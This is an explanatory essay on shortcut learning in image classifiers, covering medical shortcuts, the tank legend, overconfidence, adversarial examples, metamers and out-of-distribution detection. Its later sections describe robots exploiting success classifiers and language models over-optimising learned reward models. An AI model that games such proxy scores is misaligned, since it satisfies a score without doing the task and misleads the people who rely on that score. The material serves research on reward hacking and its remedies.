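During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers hoped that computers could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that such programs relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease. Their evidence came partly from generated counterfactual images, as in the audits of smile detectors.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for a typical medical shortcut, the marker in the corner of an X-ray that distinguishes left from right. The style of marker can differ between hospitals. If most of the sick patients in a training set come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital from its marker. Janizek and colleagues write that earlier medical networks often became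 useless when tested at hospitals other than the one where they were developed.

Their own study tested two versions of OpenFlamingo, an open, large multimodal model from 2023 that accepts pictures and text together and replies in words. Such models are not trained only to recognise skin cancer. A user shows the model a picture of a lesion and asks whether it is benign or malignant, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two words.

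Their method tests many possible features, so nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. For each picture, a separate program scores how well each word fits, using about 20,000 common English words and some medical terms. For every word, the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks its scores. They then calculate how much a small push in that direction would change the probability of "malignant", and rank the words by the size of this change.

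The first tests of the method used simple shapes and models trained to rely on known features. In 60 trials with a misleading feature, whose link with the label reversed between training and testing, the method identified the direction of the feature's effect 92 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a method that looked only at which features went together with the model's answers. The new method failed on features defined by position, such as whether a shape was on the left or the right, which heat maps handle well.

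On pictures of skin, the words that most increased a classifier's predicted probability of cancer included "tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of purple spot. Most of the pictures that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before taking a sample, not tattoos or purpura. To confirm that the ink mattered, Janizek and colleagues drew purple dots on artificial pictures of plain skin.

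The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on both light and dark skin when the model received only the question. When the prompt also included a few worked examples, the dots had this effect only on dark skin. The examples also made the model more accurate for patients with dark skin and less accurate for patients with light skin. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the examples for one group than for the other, though they did not establish this. A model of this kind therefore has no single learned concept of a malignant lesion, because the concept it applies depends partly on the prompt.

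The other version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of cancer for pictures showing a face, neck or scalp than for pictures of plain skin. This comparison is less strict than the one with the dots because it used different sets of generated pictures rather than edited copies of the same ones. If real patients' pictures have the same effect, the model could miss cancers on those parts of the body.

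In a smaller experiment, the researchers had a model distinguish normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the top features was "wiring", which matched X-rays showing pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. This evidence is weaker because the researchers only looked at the X-rays that matched best and did not add or remove wires.

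A 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues found that purple marks made a commercial skin-cancer program more likely to call a lesion malignant. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern questions whether this is a fault, since dermatologists mark the lesions that worry them and the ink therefore carries real information. Gwern argues that only a trial in working hospitals could show whether using the marks makes the program less accurate.

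Whether a classifier should use the ink depends on its purpose, as with the waterbirds and their backgrounds. A program that sorts pictures for a busy clinic might reasonably use it. A program meant to give a second opinion should not, because it would repeat the first doctor's suspicion as if it were new evidence. The ink also wouldn't help people who photograph their own skin at home.

### The tank that was never there

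Gwern mainly discusses the most famous story of this kind. In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted a network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. In the researchers' photographs, the tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

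Gwern collected dozens of versions of the tank story and found that they differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days. In others, the photos with and without tanks differed in the time of day, the shadows or the way a laboratory had developed the film. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood. No version can be traced to a report by anyone who took part. The earliest full accounts he found are in a 1991 BBC documentary and a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend".

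In the early 1960s, though, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky by email in 2013 that he had attended a talk about such a system some fifty years before, and had suggested there that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones.

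Gwern thinks this question is the likely origin of the story. As people repeated it, they turned it into a statement, and later tellers added the missing details. Secrecy would have kept Kanal's team from publishing a correction. This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction and assumes that Fredkin was listening to a talk about Kanal's project. Gwern has stronger grounds for doubting that the failure happened. Nobody has produced evidence of it, and Kanal's system removed overall brightness from its pictures, so it probably could not have made this mistake.

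He also doubts that a modern network would make this mistake. Engineers usually standardise the brightness of their pictures, train on lightened and darkened copies, and start with networks already trained on large, varied collections. He adds that a heat map would show if a network was ignoring the tank.

Clark and colleagues' work weakens the argument about heat maps, and one of their experiments comes close to recreating the tank story on purpose. They darkened half of a set of animal pictures and lightened half of a set of vehicle pictures, then trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. The networks scored 0.97 on similar pictures, but only 0.64 when dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes. Modern networks can therefore learn to rely on brightness when it correlates with class in the training pictures. These networks had still learned something about animals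 and vehicles, since guessing would have scored 0.5.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood on snow. The network learned to look for the snow. The researchers wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault with the help of LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's answers, and almost all of them did. People often retell the story as if the fault were an accident. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a rule, but not how often one does so by accident.

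### What the genuine cases have in common

Gwern also lists cases that have better evidence than the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described one from his own laboratory. Student workers photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heat map suggested that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The account is credible because it is first-hand and describes an embarrassing mistake. However, bubbles are high-contrast, so a heat map might highlight them even if the classifier didn't rely on them.

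In a 2017 competition to identify fish, a network seemed to solve the problem almost at once but then failed on the organisers' validation pictures. The boat in a photograph was enough to predict the kind of fish, and the failure on new pictures is part of the evidence that the network had relied on the boat.

Other cases on the list are only suspicions. Wu and Zhang claimed in 2016 that a network could recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. They later explained that the criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the non-criminals' pictures came from the websites of companies and other organisations. The network could have learned to tell one kind of photograph from the other, but Gwern knew of no study that had tested this.

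In the well-supported cases, the shortcut was usually a trace of something people did before or while taking the picture. Doctors drew on the skin, students worked through the insects box by box, and a crew photographed its catch on its own boat. The makeup in CelebA is probably another example, if celebrities wear it to events where photographers ask them to smile. Trainers can therefore look for shortcuts before training by asking how each picture was made.

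Dietterich advises randomising even when you don't know what you are guarding against. Photographing the insects in random order would have broken the link between bubbles and species. This remedy isn't always available, because a hospital cannot choose at random which patients' lesions will worry a doctor. Researchers then have to remove the ink from the pictures or collect others without it.

The real failures are also less complete than the one in the tank story. The smile detectors were right about nine times in ten, and the networks that relied on the watermark could still tell most cats from dogs. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car detector's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they tested it on another collection of photographs. He finds this somewhat reassuring because the detector had evidently learned something about cars. But a partial failure is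 harder to notice than a total one, and the errors can fall mostly on one group of people, such as those who smile without makeup.

The known cases give little idea of how common shortcuts are, because they include only the ones people found. Gwern notes that standard held-out data exposed most of the cases on his list. But researchers had to edit faces to test for the effects of makeup, and draw on patches of skin to test for the effects of ink.

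## What does a classifier do with inputs unlike any it was trained on?

The classifiers described so far mostly received familiar kinds of pictures, such as faces, X-rays or patches of skin. A smile detector given a car, a page of text or random dots will still output "smiling" or "not smiling", because those are its only possible outputs. On average, networks are less confident about strange inputs than about ordinary ones, but their confidence on a particular strange input can still be close to 100 per cent.

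### Where the confidence comes from

A network usually computes a score for each label and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. With two labels, only the margin m matters, which is the difference between the two scores. The confidence in the winning label is

1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 50 per cent, and a margin of 2 gives 88 per cent. Suppose the margin is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in the input with no constant added. If we multiply every number in the input by five, the margin rises from 2 to 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995 per cent. The new input is further from the boundary, but it has the same features in the same proportions, so it contains no further evidence of a smile. Training adjusts the weights to suit the training examples, and nothing in the formula lowers the confidence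 for an input that is far from all of them.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many deep networks behave the same way. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside region l, its scores are f(x) = V_l x + a_l, where each row of the matrix V_l belongs to one label.

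The theorem assumes that no region has two labels with identical rows, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network. Then for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some label for αx approaches 1 as the number α grows without bound.

To see why, imagine αx moving away from zero in a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the label with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit. (The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two labels tie for the highest rate.)

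The theorem does not apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply random noise before a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the standard networks still gave more than 98 per cent of these noise pictures a confidence above 95 per cent in all four data sets they tested.

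Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this fault. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores, and its contribution shrinks rapidly with its distance from the input. When an input is far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so a classifier with two labels gives each about 50 per cent. It still outputs one of them, but its low confidence correctly indicates that the training examples provide no basis for the choice. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

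They also tried training networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence as much as possible. The table gives average confidence, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten labels, the lowest possible value is 10.

| Pictures shown to the network | Standard training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9 | 94.8 |
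| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 100.0 | 11.2 |

The training worked for noise and helped greatly with house numbers, but made no difference for the photographs that most resembled the training data. The network had learned to be unsure about only some kinds of unfamiliar picture.

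*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) presents seemingly contrary evidence that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a smile detector trained on equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, that would be a 50 per cent probability of smiling. If 80 per cent of the training faces smiled, it would be 80 per cent, so the detector's prediction for a picture of a car can appear fairly confident even if the network follows this pattern perfectly.

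The two findings are compatible because the theorem is about multiplying a single input without limit, while the drift is a tendency across the kinds of unfamiliar input that researchers have tested. The table is consistent with both, since confidence fell on unfamiliar photographs, though not enough to separate them from ordinary ones. With standard training, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs would also have accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

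### Pictures that nobody recognises

The best-known demonstration of false confidence is Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used a program that repeatedly made random changes to pictures and kept the versions a network classified most confidently. They had hoped to obtain recognisable pictures, but a network trained on handwritten digits classified images that looked like television static as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

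A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of changes, its median confidence across a thousand categories was about 22 per cent, though it reached 99 per cent for 45 of them. Images from a program that draws patterns with symmetry and repetition fooled the network more easily. After 5,000 rounds, the median was 88 per cent, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs.

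Many of the patterns contained a recognisable clue. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some patterns repeated the same clue many times, and removing the extra copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence a little. To be classified as a baseball, a picture needs only the features that distinguish baseballs from the other categories in training, and it can lack everything else a baseball normally has.

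According to Nguyen and colleagues, this happens because the models they tested were discriminative. A discriminative model learns the probability of each label given the picture, P(y | x), and divides all possible pictures among its labels. A label's region may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy, and a picture deep inside the region gets high confidence even if it is far from every example. A generative model also estimates P(x), the probability of the picture itself, so it might be able to lower its confidence when a picture is very improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea on ImageNet at the time.

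The researchers tried adding the fooling pictures to the training data as a separate category. For digits, this failed even after fifteen rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly made patterns fell from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had made with the same drawing program, into the fooling category. It had evidently learned something about the program's style, whereas the category was meant for pictures without a recognisable object.

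*SPOOF* (2025) repeated the experiments on modern networks and found that they still gave unrecognisable pictures high confidence. The most easily fooled was a vision transformer, a newer design than the networks of 2014, and retraining on fooling pictures gave only partial protection. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) reported a related fault in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A single picture could score highly with many descriptions, even though people found it unrecognisable or unrelated to the descriptions.

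### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. It closely resembles a familiar picture, unlike television static.

In a linear classifier, such a small change can reverse the decision because its effects on the score add up across pixels. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each pixel has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If we change every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A picture with a margin of 1 in favour of "smiling" then has a margin of 1 in favour of "not smiling".

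This explains how the label can change, but not why a network would give weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that some of these patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture, with an average of zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

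E[y · f(x)] > 0.

A feature f is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x) stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change δ to every picture, that is, if E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

To find out whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked completely mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

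The new network learned something useful from the small alterations, which it should not have done if they were meaningless. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, it classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the score was 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent after normal training.

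The alterations may have added faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ears. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A harder version of the experiment avoids this problem by making the new label depend on the old one, so that every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats, and would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The network instead scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have used features that people do not see.

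These features also predict the labels of held-out pictures, so testing on those pictures cannot reveal them, and they would not be spurious under Barsbey and colleagues' definition. They are still shortcuts if the trainers meant "smiling" to depend on what a person can see in the face. An invisible change to a picture of a frowning face could then make it fit the learned concept but not the intended one.

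Researchers still dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of larger patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures from them alone.

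Some adversarial examples don't depend on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, citing examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran from which no network could learn to classify ordinary pictures. Their experiment therefore shows that networks can learn from useful features that people cannot see, but not how many adversarial examples depend on them.

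### Different pictures with the same internal description

An adversarial example makes the network respond differently to two pictures that look the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite, pairs of pictures that look different to a person but produce almost the same activity in the network. They call these pictures model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

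To make one, they recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage as it processed a natural picture. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only what the chosen stage passes on, so their activity matched as well. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original picture.

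People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers made from the early stages of all ten standard image networks in the main experiments. Recognition declined at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the pictures looked like noise. The researchers found the same pattern in networks that recognise spoken words and in image networks trained without category labels. Training on stylised pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

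Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that telling a smiley face from a person was trivial, and it is for a program with access to the raw pixels. But a network's late stages have discarded much of the picture, so two images that a person would never confuse can be practically identical there. No rule applied to the late stages alone could reliably separate such images.

Each person may also have metamers that would look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that such idiosyncratic metamers are unavoidable, since some changes to the networks reduced them. Adversarial training, for instance, made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise, though they remained harder to recognise than natural pictures.

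Much of what a network ignores appears to be specific to that network. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and people found a network's metamers easier to recognise when other networks could recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by making pictures that match the activity of several networks at once. These pictures could look natural and recognisable when the networks were convolutional, but not when they were standard transformers.

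These pictures are evidence that a learned concept includes a great many images that look like noise. A camera is unlikely to produce such an image, so the pictures do not show that the classifier makes frequent mistakes. Recognisable metamers would not prove that a network sees as people do, because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a network that simply copied its input would produce them without being able to recognise anything.

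### Can a system notice that an input is unfamiliar?

If a classifier can't be trusted with unfamiliar inputs, engineers might add a detector that flags them. Most such detectors calculate a number from the classifier's own output or internal activity and flag the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

The simplest method flags any input on which the classifier's highest confidence is low. Another common method measures how far the input's internal description r(x) lies from those of the training examples. If μ_c is the average description of the examples in category c, and Σ is a matrix recording how the descriptions vary, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

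min_c (r(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(x) − μ_c).

A large value means that the input is far from every category, after allowing for the directions in which descriptions normally vary.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the classifier has trouble choosing between its labels. A large distance means that the input has unusual values of the features the classifier happened to learn. Neither reliably shows whether the input came from a different source than the training data, which is what someone trying to detect unfamiliar inputs wants to know.

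A network can be unsure about ordinary inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a network may reasonably be unsure about them even though they are ordinary examples from the collection. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of objects from outside the ImageNet categories. Given a random picture from each group, a confidence-based method ranked the outside picture as the more unfamiliar only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary photographs. On average, the same thresholds accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

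The distance method fails when training did not require the classifier to learn the relevant feature. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its internal descriptions of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from a truck. The distance method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar categories.

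The researchers estimated how well any distance method could do by training a simple linear classifier on the internal descriptions of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, labeled as such. A real detector would never have these labels. Even with the largest network they tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect score on a difficult set of new objects. Scores improved with network size, but slowly.

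Li and colleagues considered several possible remedies:

- **Combining confidence with distance** helped with some networks and collections but not consistently.
- **Measuring disagreement among several plausible networks** works less well as training data accumulates, because the data leave less room for the networks to disagree. Strange inputs do not stop existing when the training set grows.
- **Training for low confidence on a set of outside pictures** improved detection in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar objects, which the classifier ought to have recognised.
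- **Adding an "anything else" category** worked only for things like the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but often failed with hamsters and mice.

Generative models, which Nguyen and colleagues had hoped might help, have a different problem. They cannot distinguish rare ordinary inputs from inputs that come from another source unless they also have information about that source. Suppose ordinary inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and inputs from another source follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model of the ordinary inputs gives −3 a much lower probability density than 2, so it would flag −3 first. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the ordinary source as under the other one, while 2 is about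 seven times as likely under the other source.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the detectors usually do better than chance and the researchers agree that training on many categories helps. A hospital might think a detector worth having if it caught a third of the unsuitable scans and raised a few false alarms, but the absence of a warning would be poor evidence that a scan was ordinary.

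### Would a warning settle the smiley face?

A detector could fail to flag a smiley face. If the drawing's curve and dots produce nearly the same activity in the network's later layers as a photograph of a smiling mouth and eyes, much as the dogs produced nearly the same activity as the cats, both the confidence and the distance will look normal.

Suppose instead that the detector is perfect and flags the smiley face as unlike anything in training. It should also flag the smile on a half-burned face from Yudkowsky's example, so we cannot tell from the warning alone whether either picture counts as a smile.

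Li and colleagues count the change from photographs to cartoons as a covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged. That is right for someone indexing pictures by expression. For Hibbard, it would be a semantic shift, because a drawing that only resembles a smiling person belongs to a new class. Nobody can tell which kind of shift the smiley face is without knowing the intended concept.

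A designer could have the system treat every flagged input as "not smiling". This would exclude the smiley face whenever the detector flagged it, but it would also exclude the smile on the burned face. The system could instead pass flagged inputs to a person, who may know which concept the trainers intended.

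## What changes when something searches for inputs that the classifier accepts?

A machine rewarded by a smile detector tries many possibilities and keeps those the detector accepts, so the inputs with the highest scores matter most. A photographer at a public event, by contrast, isn't trying to get a particular answer from the detector. The machine's search causes a distribution shift even if nothing else in the world changes. It leads towards inputs that fit the learned concept, whether or not they also fit the intended one.

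### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose a program searches a set of candidates in which ten are what its user wants and a million are not. The classifier accepts all ten correct candidates and 0.1 per cent of the incorrect ones. That is about 1,000 incorrect candidates, so about 99 per cent of what it accepts is wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, the same classifier would be 99.95 per cent accurate.

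In general, if a share π of the candidates is real, and the classifier accepts a share t of the real ones and a share f of the impostors, the share of accepted candidates that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, f determines the result. In this example, f would have to fall to 0.001 per cent for even half of the accepted candidates to be real. Engineers would struggle to confirm a rate that low, because they would expect only one error per 100,000 impostors tested.

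This calculation favours the classifier because it assumes that the impostors in the search resemble those in the test, and that the program picks at random among the candidates that pass. Most searches keep the highest-scoring candidate instead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a program produces each of two reasonable outputs 49 per cent of the time and a poor one 2 per cent of the time. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it rises with quality in ordinary use, but it is highest for the rare, poor output.

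If the program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps the poor output whenever that output appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. Without any change to the score, this probability rises from 2 per cent for one output to 18 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for a hundred.

### Robots rewarded by a success classifier

Engineers sometimes use a classifier as a robot's reward because they can recognise success more easily than they can write a program to measure it. For a robot that drapes a cloth over a box, they might collect photographs of well-draped cloths and train a classifier on them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that chooses its movements, to raise the classifier's score. The robot may reach a situation unlike any in the classifier's training data and receive a high score without draping the cloth. Researchers call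 this exploiting the classifier.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier in simulation to tell successful states from an equal number of states reached by random movement. They then kept the classifier fixed while a policy learned from rewards based on its output. In one task, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal three metres away. It finished an average of about 2.7 metres from the goal with one form of the reward and about 3.9 metres with another, which was further away than it started.

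The fix was to keep training the classifier, using states the current policy reached as new negative examples. If the policy finds a state that the classifier accepts even though the task hasn't succeeded, that state soon appears among the negatives and its score falls. With this method, the ant finished about 0.6 metres from the goal under both forms of the reward. In a task where a robot arm pushed an object, the final distance fell from 0.25 to about 0.1. The improvement in a simple maze was smaller than the variation between runs.

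Some of the new negatives will be real successes once the policy starts to work. But the original successes remain among the positives, so the classifier is trained on both labels for similar states and cannot confidently reject those states.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) added regular checks by a person. At each check, their program asked the person whether the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last check was a success. This worked better than asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain. The policy seeks out high scores, so the harmful mistakes are states that the classifier wrongly accepts, and asking about a state with a middling score is unlikely to find one.

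They tested the methods on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. For each task they supplied 80 pictures of success, and a person answered between 25 and 75 questions during training. The table gives success rates in per cent over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions to a person | Robot's own states as negatives | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
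| Draping a cloth over a box | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

A success rate of zero doesn't prove that the policy exploited the classifier, because robots also fail when a reward gives them too little guidance. In a simulated door-opening task, most of Singh and colleagues' robots failed even with a correct reward, which they received only on success. The cloth result is better evidence of exploitation, because fifty answers about the highest-scoring states raised the success rate from zero to 100%. However, the answers may also have helped by supplying new examples of a well-draped cloth.

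According to Singh and colleagues, a classifier that stays fixed can avoid exploitation only if its negative examples cover every kind of state the robot might reach. Their method needs far fewer negative examples because the robot's search reveals which ones are missing. The method also depends on the robot being slow and harmless enough for a person to answer in time, and Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent machine would not meet that condition.

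### Language models and the scores they train on

Companies that make chatbots use a similar method. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model can then score any answer, and further training adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A reward model outputs a number instead of one of two labels, but it also learns from a limited set of examples and then guides a search.

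Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as the search goes on. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then searched for answers with high proxy scores, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers call this over-optimisation.

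To measure the amount of searching, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the answers before and after optimisation. For the best of n answers it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score fits

R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

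α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked, though the experiments covered only two sizes.

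Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of the same width. Answers that score four points above the mean on the proxy would then average only two points above the mean on the gold score. They would still be better, on average, than answers three points above the mean on the proxy, so more searching would always help a little.

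The gold score can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the search continues. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the search will then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Length would no longer indicate quality in that range. They expect effects of this kind to account for most of the fall, but this is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

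The gold score need not follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every answer's score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true quality rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The result depends on whether the errors favour answers that the search can reach.

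Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

### How far do more data and repeated correction help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each proxy reached, at any amount of searching, grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

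Their theory treats the qualities of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot help anyone choose better than the best of those. If K is the KL divergence that the search may use, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

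σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Searching further therefore helps only until K is about as large as the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Beyond that point, it risks over-optimising the proxy. More data raises this limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, but it also implies steeply diminishing returns.

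The data in that study came from the original language model, whereas the robots improved with data from their own attempts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried the same approach with language models. After each round, they collected comparisons of the model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Over-optimisation shrank over four rounds, and reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did much better than those trained only on those from the latest round. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

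The experiment used small models, with a gold model again in place of people. The result roughly agrees with a prediction by Gao and colleagues, who calculated under simplifying assumptions that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Fresh comparisons reduce the loss from unfamiliar answers, but in this calculation they don't change the loss from ordinary noise.

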